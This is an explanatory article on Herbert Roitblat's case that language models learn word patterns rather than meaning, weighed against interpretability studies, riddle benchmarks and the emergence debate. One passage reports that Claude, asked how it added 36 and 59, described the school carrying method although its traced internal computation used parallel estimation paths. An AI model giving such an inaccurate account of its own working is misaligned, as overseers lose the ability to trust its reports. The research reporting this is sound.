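# Herbert Roitblat on GPT-3, ChatGPT and whether language models understand

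## Who is Herbert Roitblat, and what does he say a language model learns?

Herbert Roitblat is a psychologist and data scientist who doubts that large language models understand the text they produce. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since 2022 Roitblat has argued that these models learn patterns in how people use words, not what the words mean, and that their successes do not show reasoning or general intelligence. He thinks a machine could understand in principle, and has written about how one might be built, but he does not think predicting text is enough.

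Roitblat came to language models after studying dolphins and working on search technology for lawyers. The Electronic Discovery Institute's *The Executive Team* lists a degree from Reed College, a doctorate in psychology from Berkeley, a first post at Columbia and a professorship at the University of Hawaii from 1985 to 2002. His academic papers include work on dolphin biosonar and neural network models of the dolphin's senses. He co-founded two companies, DolphinSearch and OrcaTec, in electronic discovery, which involves searching company files for evidence in lawsuits. NACLE's *Lecturer Bios*, a list of teachers of continuing legal education, credits him with four patents on conceptual search. He was also the technology expert in the Global Aerospace case, in which a court approved the use of software to pick out relevant documents, known as predictive coding, over the other side's objections.

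Anyone who searches documents for a living soon finds that words and ideas do not match one to one. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) traces his interest in this problem to the late 1980s, when he noticed that his dictionary gave 82 definitions of "strike". Just as often, different words express the same idea. If one medical record describes a patient as "feverish" and another records "a temperature of 104", a search for either phrase misses the other. Roitblat has addressed this gap between words and ideas in everything he has since written about language models.

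Roitblat made his general case against current AI before ChatGPT, in *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (Roitblat, 2020, MIT Press), which surveys the field from hand-written rules to deep learning. A TechTalks review from March 2021, *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, quotes his thesis that in every branch of AI, people first put the problem into a form that a computer can handle. They choose how to represent it, how to measure success and how the system updates itself, and the machine then searches within the space they have laid out. He argues that a general intelligence would have to notice a problem, define it and find its own way of representing it. Roitblat told the reviewer that models like GPT-3 were significant achievements, but that they were "plagiarists with a layer of abstraction" and had no relation to anything except language.

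Roitblat later wrote about OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher in *The understanding debate*, published on 27 January 2022. A second TechTalks article, *ChatGPT: It's only words*, followed on 9 March 2023. Next came *Language Models Not Artificial General Intelligence*, a reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who had declared that artificial general intelligence was already here. The reply is undated, but the piece it answers was recent when Bender and Hanna (2023) criticized it in detail on their podcast on 23 October 2023. An undated companion piece, *Claims That Large Language Models Achieve Higher Cognitive Functions Are Bogus*, mentions GPT-4. The essay on machine understanding dates from May 2024, and a long LinkedIn article, *State of thought on GenAI*, dates from about November 2024, just after OpenAI's model o1 appeared. *Some things to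 know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), a paper from February 2025, appears to be his latest text on the subject. For the trials he reports running himself, Roitblat used GPT-3 and a version of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier, both far weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Roitblat gives the example of "unfriendly", which divides into "un", "friend" and "ly", though he adds that real tokens match words only roughly.

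For each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before:

P(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make that token a little more probable. Mathematically, training lowers the sum of −log P over all the tokens in the training text. To write new text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

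Claude Shannon described the principle in 1948, pointing out that words in running text are predictable and that more context brings the predictions closer to real English. Shannon's contemporaries could use only a few words of context. Roitblat says Gopher had a context of 2,048 tokens and 280 billion parameters, and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Roitblat got one part of this wrong in March 2023, when he wrote that GPT learns to predict each word in its 2,048-word context "from the other 2047". That is closer to a different family of models, the best known being Google's BERT, which fill gaps using the text on both sides. A GPT model uses only earlier text, so it predicts the fifth token from the first four. Roitblat had described prediction from earlier tokens in 2022, and the 2024 essay again speaks of "preceding words", so the error looks like a slip, and it does little to weaken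 his main claim.

Roitblat made a more important point in the same article but did not pursue it. Even GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of words and contexts, so the model cannot store each combination and has to compress them. Roitblat takes the result to be a blurred copy of the language patterns. But describing the training task does not settle what a network has to learn in order to do it well. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a similar objection to calling the models "just next-token predictors". They argue that people who use the phrase to deny cognition need to justify that denial further.

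### Words known by their neighbours

The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives similar embeddings to tokens that appear in similar contexts. The theory behind this is distributional semantics, which holds that one can recover a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. The linguist Zellig Harris set out the theory in the 1950s.

Roitblat accepts that models can learn what words mean relative to other words, and he writes that this will sometimes appear to be enough. His 2022 article gives the example of a reader who learns the word "hapax" from a sentence explaining that it is a word found just once in a body of writing. The neighbouring words are enough to teach it, at least "in some sense". But he denies that the model contains anything else for the words to be about. His March 2023 article compares language models to Plato's prisoners,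 who see only shadows of the world on the wall of a cave. The models are worse off, he argues, because they have only descriptions of the shadows.

Two small examples are meant to show what goes missing. The first, from the 2024 essay, is a pair of sentences about a team that struggles for three quarters of a game. They are identical except that one ends with "they had won" and the other with "they had lost".

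If these two sentences were the whole training set, "won" and "lost" should mean nearly the same thing according to distributional semantics, because both follow the same thirteen words and come before only a full stop. This reasoning is correct for the two sentences.

More text makes it easier to distinguish "won" from "lost". Reports of a win tend to go on to describe celebrations and a trophy, while reports of a defeat tend to go on to injuries and a coach under pressure. A GPT model has to predict those later tokens from earlier ones, including "won" or "lost", so training pushes the network to treat the two words differently even when everything before them is identical. Earlier text also helps the model predict which word comes next. If the final score appears three paragraphs earlier, only one of the two words fits. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, and current models can take in hundreds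 of thousands.

Roitblat partly grants this. He writes that a huge training set may let a model learn more relations than his two sentences contain, though it would still follow "this kind of distributional pattern". He had made the opposing case himself two years earlier, in the 2022 article. It discusses a test sentence in which John pours water from a bottle into a glass "until it was empty", or "until it was full", and the machine must identify what "it" refers to. Hector Levesque, who devised this type of test, expected statistics about text to help little, because opposites appear in such similar surrounding text. Roitblat replied that nobody had checked this with 300 billion tokens and a 2,048-token context, and that the statistics might well be enough at that scale. If they can separate "full" from "empty", they can also separate "won" from "lost", so the "won" and "lost" pair is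 a poor guide to what a large model will get wrong. The pair can still illustrate his deeper claim that a model learns any difference between the words only from other words.

The second example has numbers. In the LinkedIn article Roitblat compares word vectors from Word2Vec, a method that Google researchers published in 2013. "Hot" has a similarity of 0.52 to "cool" and only 0.43 to "warm". He does not name the measure, but the usual one for such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them,

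cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On this measure "hot" is nearer to something like its opposite than to its near-synonym. The reason is easy to see. Soup, weather and coffee can all be hot or cool, so the two words keep the same company. (They also share a slang life as words of approval, which "warm" does not, and this may have pushed the figure up.)

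The example is a good reason not to assume that words with similar vectors mean the same thing, but it does not establish that the vectors lack the difference between hot and cool. A Word2Vec vector typically has hundreds of numbers, and a cosine reduces two vectors to one number. Two vectors can be close overall and still differ consistently in the ways associated with steam and ice.

Word2Vec is also much simpler than a language model. It gives each word a single fixed vector, whatever sentence the word is in. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT, starts with a fixed vector and revises it layer by layer using the preceding tokens, so "cool" gets a different vector after "the water was" than after "the jacket looked". Roitblat writes that embedding vectors are all the models have of word meaning. That is true of Word2Vec, but most of a large transformer's parameters are in the layers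 that revise the vectors.

Developers have also added to the training. Roitblat mentions human feedback, which he describes as a way to prefer some fill-ins over others. Recent models also get long further training on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on how closely it resembles existing text. "Language patterns" was a fair description of what GPT-3 learned from, but it leaves out a growing part of what shapes later models' answers.

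### What the reader brings

Roitblat argued in a January 2022 article that language models have no meanings, and that their output seems meaningful because readers put the meaning there. He played a trick on his readers to make the point. The article opens by announcing that a deep learning model has written a personality profile of each reader, and that people rate their profiles 4.5 out of 5 on average.

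No such model existed. The profile came from a 1949 study by the psychologist Bertram Forer, who had students complete a personality assessment and promised each of them an individual report. Every student got the same text. By Roitblat's account, they rated its fit at 4.5 out of 5 on average. Paul Meehl later named this the Barnum effect. Fortune-tellers rely on it when they offer a vague "fact" and let the client find the significance. On Roitblat's reading, the oracle at Delphi also relied on it when telling King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire by going to war. Croesus thought this meant the Persian empire, but he destroyed his own.

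Roitblat then tried GPT-3 on the opening of Raymond Chandler's story "Red Wind", in which a hot desert wind sets everyone in Los Angeles on edge. He used the default settings and says he did not select or edit the results. Twice, GPT-3 reproduced Chandler's own text almost to the end of the paragraph. Among the other continuations, one has the wind bringing October fires, and another has it knocking down a power line and blacking out the San Fernando Valley. A third has people on an old bus, eating an apple and talking about the Dodgers, and a fourth moves to a funeral and a frightened child. Roitblat found them all more or less coherent and asked whether anything in them pointed to understanding beyond the co-occurrence of words.

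The repeated passage is good evidence of memorisation, but the rest is hard to interpret. GPT-3 linked the Santa Ana winds with fire, autumn and Los Angeles, as either a model of word patterns or a writer who knew California would. Roitblat did not say what a continuation would have to contain to count as a sign of understanding, and he had no human continuations for comparison. He also allows that the meaning of a human author's passage is often what the reader ascribes to it. If so, a reader's willingness to find meaning in a passage does not show whether a person or a model wrote it.

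The Barnum effect explains less than Roitblat's use of it suggests. Forer's profile worked because it was vague enough to fit nearly anyone. A mood piece about the wind is somewhat vague too, as is much chatbot conversation, so the warning still applies there. But a computer program that a model writes either runs or crashes, however generously someone reads it. Roitblat needs another explanation for that kind of output. His is that the model has seen similar problems before, which is also part of his criticism of benchmarks.

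### Fluency and intelligence

The Barnum argument rests on a more general one, that people take fluent speech as a sign of a good mind and are often wrong to. The March 2023 article gives several examples. A person can memorise a speech in a foreign language without being able to say another word of it. Aphasia takes away language but, Roitblat writes, leaves intelligence unchanged. People with Williams syndrome, a developmental disorder, start speaking late but become fluent and talkative despite mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Helen Keller went from about 70 signs to writing books, and he sees no reason to think that her intelligence changed when she acquired language. He adds that people almost certainly had some intelligence before language emerged, which he dates to between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago. In the LinkedIn article he cites Lawrence Barsalou's finding that people readily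 form categories they have no word for, such as things to take from a burning house.

Brain research gives the general idea some support. A guest on the podcast Brain Inspired said a large body of data shows that the brain's language network is distinct from its networks for other kinds of thinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) reports that researchers have applied a related distinction to language models, separating formal linguistic competence, which is command of vocabulary and grammar, from functional competence, which is everything else needed to use language in the world, such as problem solving. On that account, the models have strong formal competence but fall short on functional competence, though this now needs checking against newer models.

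These examples show less about machines than Roitblat takes from them. Aphasia, Keller and the burning house all suggest that a mind can do without language, or without the particular word, and so that intelligence doesn't require language. But language could be unnecessary for intelligence and still be enough to produce it, and the question about a language model is whether a system can get intelligence from language, given enough of it. Only Williams syndrome and the memorised speech bear on that question, since in both the fluency exceeds the ability. They are enough to show that we can't infer that a system thinks well because it talks well, as plenty of people were doing with ChatGPT in early 2023.

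Findings about the human brain cannot show that a language model does not think. The brain's regions are largely specialised from the start. Nobody builds a separate language region into a transformer, and experiments on the network would have to determine whether training produces something that performs the functions of the brain's other regions. Roitblat's own view of language, which he calls a tool for expanding intelligence, also suggests that a model could learn more than he allows. If people have spent thousands of years putting the results of their thinking into words, a system that learns from those words has more than grammar to learn from.

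People have continued to make this argument since the models that prompted it were superseded. Benjamin Riley of the venture Cognitive Resonance also argued, in an essay for The Verge, that language models are limited because language is different from intelligence. Futurism reported on the essay in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*. In his view, a person without language can still think, but nothing is left of a language model without language. In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer rollofthedice2 replied that nothing is left of a brain without neural activity either. This is a good reply, because removing what a system is made of will stop it working, whatever it was doing before.

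## What would understanding require, and do language models have any of it?

Roitblat thinks that understanding a sentence means connecting its words to concepts that exist apart from the words. He set out this theory in the May 2024 essay, starting from John Locke's 1689 claim that words are signs for ideas. A speaker has an idea and picks words for it. The listener, helped by expectations, picks an idea that fits those words, and communication succeeds when the two ideas roughly match. A machine's counterpart to an idea would be a representation more abstract than any string of tokens, which the machine could use to explain, predict and draw conclusions. Roitblat thinks current models have no such representations and that the listener has to supply the ideas.

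### Pigeons and electrons

Roitblat compares language models to behaviourism's picture of the mind. Behaviourism was the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without referring to thoughts. B. F. Skinner, its leading figure, held that a person says "Mozart" on hearing a symphony because other people rewarded that response in the past. Roitblat sees training a language model as much the same process, with parameter adjustments in place of rewards.

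Roitblat sees one big difference between psychology and the study of language models. Psychologists could observe behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, so they had to ask whether thoughts were necessary to explain what they saw. Roitblat says we already know a language model's mechanism because engineers built it. He concludes that anyone who credits the model with more than associations needs extraordinary evidence.

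To say what "more" would be, he borrows a distinction that Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew in 1948. An intervening variable only summarises a relation between observations. Electrical resistance is an example:

R = V / I

If researchers define reasoning as a good score on reasoning tests, reasoning can't explain the score. Roitblat compares this to electrical resistance, which is defined as the voltage across a wire divided by the current through it, and so can't explain why the voltage drops. Electrons can explain the drop. They are a hypothetical construct, something that scientists think exists and that accounts for the observations. Roitblat also imagines two people who pass the bar exam with the same score, one who studied law and one who memorised the answers without learning any law. He puts meaning, as distributional semantics describes it, in the same category as resistance,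 because it only summarises which words occur together.

### From the Chinese Room to folk theories

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, tried to explain meaning through observation rather than through other words. They thought a sentence had meaning only if observation could verify it or if it followed logically from sentences that observation could verify. Roitblat agrees that logic alone can't supply meaning. "All x are y, A is an x, so A is a y" is valid, but we can't call it true until we know what the letters stand for. He says the positivists failed because observations can be mistaken, deduction preserves truth but doesn't add any, and scientific claims go beyond the observations made so far.

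In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside see a perfect conversation, though nobody inside understands it. Searle concluded that running a program could never be enough for a computer to understand. Roitblat finds this arbitrary, since it reserves meaning for brains. He prefers Stevan Harnad's 1990 version, the symbol grounding problem, which is the question of how symbols could mean something to the system itself and not only to the people reading them. Harnad compared getting meaning from symbols alone to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, and proposed tying the basic symbols to sensory experience.

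Roitblat doubts that the senses are enough. Truth and goodness don't look like anything, and solitaire and football have no sensory feature in common. A wax apple may look delicious to someone who knows not to eat it. He concludes that concepts are more like folk theories, the informal explanations people use to make sense of the world. A small child who gets cotton candy at the zoo will expect it on every later visit. Her theory goes beyond the evidence and may be wrong, but she can revise it.

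Understanding, then, means connecting language to theory-like concepts that are separate from the statistics of language. Roitblat thinks they come from both linguistic and non-linguistic experience, and that they would be hypothetical constructs, as electrons are. He suggests testing machines for:

- judgements of similarity that change with context
- representations of objects, including the knowledge that hidden objects still exist
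- representations of cause and effect
- entailment (if Schroeder is the ninth chancellor, the ninth chancellor is Schroeder)
- the physics of motion
- meanings, and not just token patterns
- categories with more and less typical members

He warns that a model could meet these criteria without understanding, so he treats them as hints for research rather than proof of understanding. This caution is sensible, but it means he never says what result would change his mind.

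Roitblat's account allows for machines that understand. He says that understanding requires neither a biological brain nor consciousness, and he takes no position on whether having a body matters. He therefore disagrees with a tradition that *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) traces through Searle, which holds that nothing can understand without subjective experience. He treats whether a given model understands as a question for experiments.

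### A kilogram of feathers

For his own experiment, Roitblat asked ChatGPT a single question, whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more. ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, although the same reply correctly gave a kilogram as about 2.2 pounds. Roitblat then searched Google for several wordings of the question to estimate how often each had appeared in the training text.

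| Wording after "Which weighs more" | Google results |
|---|---|
| a pound of lead or a pound of feathers | 4,750 |
| a pound of feathers or a pound of lead | 1,240 |
| a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of lead | 7 |
| a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead | 1 |

The only match for Roitblat's own wording dated from March 2024, after ChatGPT was trained. He inferred that the familiar riddle, rather than the meaning of the words, had determined ChatGPT's answer.

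This is plausible, but one reply and four search counts are thin support for it. Google's counts are rough, and they describe the web in 2024, not ChatGPT's training data. Other researchers have since run much larger versions of the experiment. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 97 famous puzzles to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. The altered version removes the trick by having him ride out on Monday.

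| Test | Who answered | Original, % correct | Altered, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpuzzles (2025) | GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| | o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| | o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Riddles (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| | people | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Across all nine models in the riddle study, accuracy fell from 84.9% on the original riddles to 50.7% on the altered ones, and 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The altered riddles often still end with "How is this possible?", which hints at a trick, but people saw the same hint and still did well. Fascendini and colleagues also measured memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the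 original and the less often it solved the altered version. This finding is close to what Roitblat claimed, and the evidence for it is much better than his.

Longer reasoning helps, but not always. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model took "permanently" to mean "temporarily" and calculated the usual growth. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 puzzles, found that prompting models to think in a structured way reliably improved their results but did not close the gap.

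These failures show that familiar wording can mislead a model, but they don't show that the model relies on wording alone. Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic, so that a puzzle about chameleons changing colour became one about football fans changing teams. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. So on some of these problems, the models could do the reasoning, but their memory of the famous puzzle interfered. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each recite 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini did far better on the altered ones, so memorising a riddle doesn't force a model to give the stock answer. Fascendini and colleagues also ran every model without extended reasoning, and stronger models have come out since, so their averages probably understate how well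 today's best systems would do.

### If meaning were only word statistics

Roitblat also argues, without needing an experiment, that a word's meaning is more than the pattern of contexts in which it appears. If meaning were only that pattern, everything a language model outputs would be correct by definition, even the invented facts that people call hallucinations, because its output follows those patterns. But people can tell that hallucinations are wrong, so they must know something about meaning that word patterns leave out.

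The argument conflates meaning and truth. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" uses every word in its normal sense, and it is false because the capital is Canberra. Someone who thinks usage determines what words mean can still call the sentence false. A model also learns only an approximation of the patterns in its training text, so its output can fail to match even those patterns.

It is also hard to find anyone who holds the view Roitblat attacks, which he describes as distributional semantics "taken to the extreme". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe Harris's original proposal as the idea that one could infer a word's meaning from its contexts. One can accept that without thinking that the contexts are the meaning, just as a doctor can infer a fever from a thermometer reading without thinking that the reading is the fever. Agüera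 y Arcas has argued that statistics can amount to understanding, but his claim is about what a system can gain by learning statistics, and it doesn't imply that every output is true.

Roitblat adds that a hallucination is at least as statistically valid as a correct answer. Anthropic's research on its Claude models suggests that their internal workings can distinguish the two. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit that makes Claude decline questions by default and a signal for familiar names that switches it off. Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When researchers turned on the signal, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. The signal sometimes misfires without interference, which is one way hallucinations arise.

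### What the training task leaves open

Roitblat's case depends on the premise that we know a model holds only associations between tokens, because we know how engineers designed and trained it. But engineers choose only the layout of the network and the training task, while training sets the billions of parameter values that determine what the network computes. Training favours any computation that predicts well and that the network can implement. Roitblat's own example of two lawyers supports this objection, because they sat the same exam, and knowing what was on it doesn't tell us which of them learned the law.

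In *Language writ large*, Harnad agrees with Roitblat that ChatGPT does not understand, but adds that we don't understand how it can do what it does. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the sceptical assumption that a model is a "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that passes for a person by looking up prepared answers, and then checking whether the evidence refutes it. This keeps Roitblat's demand for evidence without assuming that he already knows the mechanism. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that well-controlled tests of behaviour can reveal structure in a network as they can in a brain, but warn that shallow shortcuts also produce right answers. Researchers can check for shortcuts by looking inside the network.

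### Othello boards

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small GPT-style network to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without ever giving it an image or description of the board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, that could identify the contents of each square from the network's internal activity.

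A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity to match a different position. The network's moves changed to suit the new board, which is why the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the internal board as a cause of the moves. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network labels squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that simple vector arithmetic can change these labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all seven had learned the board layout.

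### Tracing a commercial model

Othello is a simple game with exact rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influence one another, then tested their findings by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

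In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut in parallel that skipped the Texas step, so it was using both association and something more like inference.

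They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used much of the same machinery in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave an opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. This model evidently can represent that two words are opposites, even though Roitblat's "won" and "lost" example suggests that word patterns can make opposites look alike.

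To add 36 and 59, Claude follows two paths at once. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. The same "6 plus 9" feature also helps to predict times in astronomical tables and the publication years of journal volumes, so the model has learned a reusable part of addition rather than simply storing the answer to each sum. But when the researchers asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Roitblat had written that repeating explanatory language similar to the training text is not understanding, and Claude's explanation is a clear case of such repetition.

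Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. Their cases show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common the mechanisms are.

### Good predictions without the right theory

The strongest evidence on Roitblat's side comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

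F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's answers and got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

They also returned to Othello. If a network has learned the board, it should learn new tasks that depend on the board more easily, and it should treat two move lists alike if they lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. In another test, a network often reconstructed the wrong board but one with the right set of legal moves, so it had recovered "enough of" the board for the task it was trained on.

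These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a network can represent a board position and use it to choose moves, yet fail to use it for anything else. The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained from scratch were small and specialised, so their results don't settle what a large general model learns, which researchers still debate. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that language models already represent the world in their internal activity and use tokens only as an interface. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) notes a recent argument that a model can form such a representation from a prompt without being able to use it in later predictions. Its title indicates that a few worked examples can get the model to use it.

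### Do these structures count as concepts?

By the 1948 distinction, the Texas features look more like electrons than like resistance. Nobody can change a wire's resistance without changing the ratio of voltage to current, because resistance is that ratio. But researchers can change the Texas features without changing the prompt, and get a different answer. The features are part of what produces the output, so they can help to explain it. Roitblat could reply that "Texas" is only the researchers' label for a statistical pattern. The labels are certainly rough, but the features can still affect the output.

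Roitblat's definition of understanding also requires the concepts to be theory-like and "separate from the statistics of language". The second condition could mean only that the model must represent an idea apart from particular words, in which case the features that Claude shares across languages are good candidates. It could also mean that the model must learn the idea from something other than language, in which case no text-only model could qualify, whatever researchers found inside it. Roitblat says that concepts come partly from non-linguistic experience, but he gives no argument that they must, and many current models also learn from images.

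Roitblat's list of properties is more useful because researchers can test each item. The results so far are uneven. Claude 3.5 Haiku can connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, but the orbit network failed badly on the physics of motion. On entailment, Fascendini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Roitblat's example of the ninth chancellor is almost exactly the same.

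## Does success at many tasks show reasoning or general intelligence?

Most people who credit language models with intelligence point to what the models can do rather than what researchers have found inside them. In 2020 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence", and Roitblat opened his January 2022 article with the remark. In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that general intelligence had arrived. They argued that the best models did well "even on novel tasks they were not trained for", and compared them to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accused the pair of changing the standard for general intelligence.

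In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues made the related claim that some abilities emerge, meaning that small models lack them and larger ones have them. They explain in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that only versions of GPT-3 above a certain size could multiply two-digit numbers, and nobody had explicitly trained them to do it.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023 by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft, makes perhaps the best-known claim of this kind, based on tests of an early GPT-4. Roitblat does not appear to have replied to them by name, and his May 2024 essay, late-2024 article and February 2025 paper do not mention their work. His closest answer is his reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who also argued from the range of tasks that models can do.

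### Many tasks or one

Roitblat replied that all these tasks are really one task, predicting the next word from the words before it. He said the "multiple" in "multiple tasks" is "in the eye of the beholder". If the training text contains the problem, or one like it, the model will continue the text correctly. He appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory, to argue that word probabilities are enough to explain the results and there is no need to add reasoning.

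But a single task can be broad. Roitblat wrote in 2022 that a large enough language model can solve any problem that people can represent as predicting a sequence. Proofs, computer programs and legal briefs are all sequences, so this one task covers much of what people do with their minds.

By 2025 Roitblat had improved the argument. He wrote that generality depends on how many types of problem a system can solve, not how many problems. A pocket calculator can do an almost endless number of sums without being general. He also predicted that a model can solve a problem if and only if its training text contains patterns it can paraphrase.

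### What a right answer proves

In *State of thought on GenAI*, Roitblat calls paraphrase the "default hypothesis" for anything clever a model writes. He says people who see reasoning in it are affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing "if A then B; B; therefore A". For example, Abraham Lincoln would be dead if robots from outer space had killed him, but the fact that he is dead doesn't mean they did.

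Roitblat's main example is WinoGrande, a set of questions like the one about the bottle and the glass. An older question of this type uses the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The designers thought a machine would need common sense to tell the difference. Roitblat suggests that "feared" may simply appear more often near "councilmen", and "advocated" near "demonstrators". Ten models had scored above 85% when he wrote, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how any of them did it. WinoGrande's creators used a program to remove questions that could be answered from word associations, but they could not guarantee it caught them all.

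The answers may also have been in the models' training data. Developers train models on most of the public web, which includes many published tests. *State of thought on GenAI* cites a finding that ChatGPT did 48% better on programming problems from the site LeetCode that appeared before its training than on those that appeared afterwards.

Roitblat is right that a correct answer doesn't prove reasoning. It can still be evidence of reasoning, and how strong the evidence is depends on how likely the model was to succeed without it. Bayes' theorem gives the calculation:

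P(R | S) = P(S | R) P(R) / [P(S | R) P(R) + P(S | M) P(M)]

Here R means that the model reasons, M that it only mimics, and S that it succeeds. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model reasons. On some new test, a reasoning model would succeed 80% of the time and a mimic 5% of the time. If the model succeeds, the chance that it reasons rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Now suppose that the answers were on the web, so that a mimic would succeed 70% of the time. The same success raises the chance only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.63), or about 11%. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

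The Lincoln example is absurd because everyone born in 1809 is dead, with or without robots, so his death is no evidence of robots. Roitblat accepts arguments from effects to causes when the other explanations are worse. In the same article he praises Einstein for proposing that light comes in particles. Nobody had seen them, but they explained observations that nothing else could. So his disagreement with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is about how much mimicry can explain. It can explain much of the success on published tests, although even the LeetCode figure implies that ChatGPT solved some of the newer problems.

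### Three-digit sums

Roitblat has little patience with emergence. He compares it to the old theory that life arises spontaneously from dead matter, and quotes Mary Shelley's story of a piece of vermicelli that began to move in a glass case. Roitblat's May 2024 essay has a better argument, which draws on work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

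Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Stanford HAI explains that the usual scoring treats a sum with one wrong digit as completely wrong. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability p, and that a mistake in one digit doesn't affect the others. The chance that it gets all n digits right is then

pⁿ

| Chance of getting each digit right | All 3 digits right | All 10 digits right |
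|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but someone who looks only at the last column might think it had suddenly learned to add. Quanta Magazine reports that larger models improved gradually and predictably when the researchers gave partial credit for each digit.

The answer to 123 + 456 is 579. With partial credit for correct digits, 479, 519 and 576 are equally close, because each has one wrong digit. Roitblat says none of these answers suggests any knowledge of addition. A child who lines up the columns and carries can add numbers of any length. Larger models also train on more text, so he thinks they may have memorised more sums.

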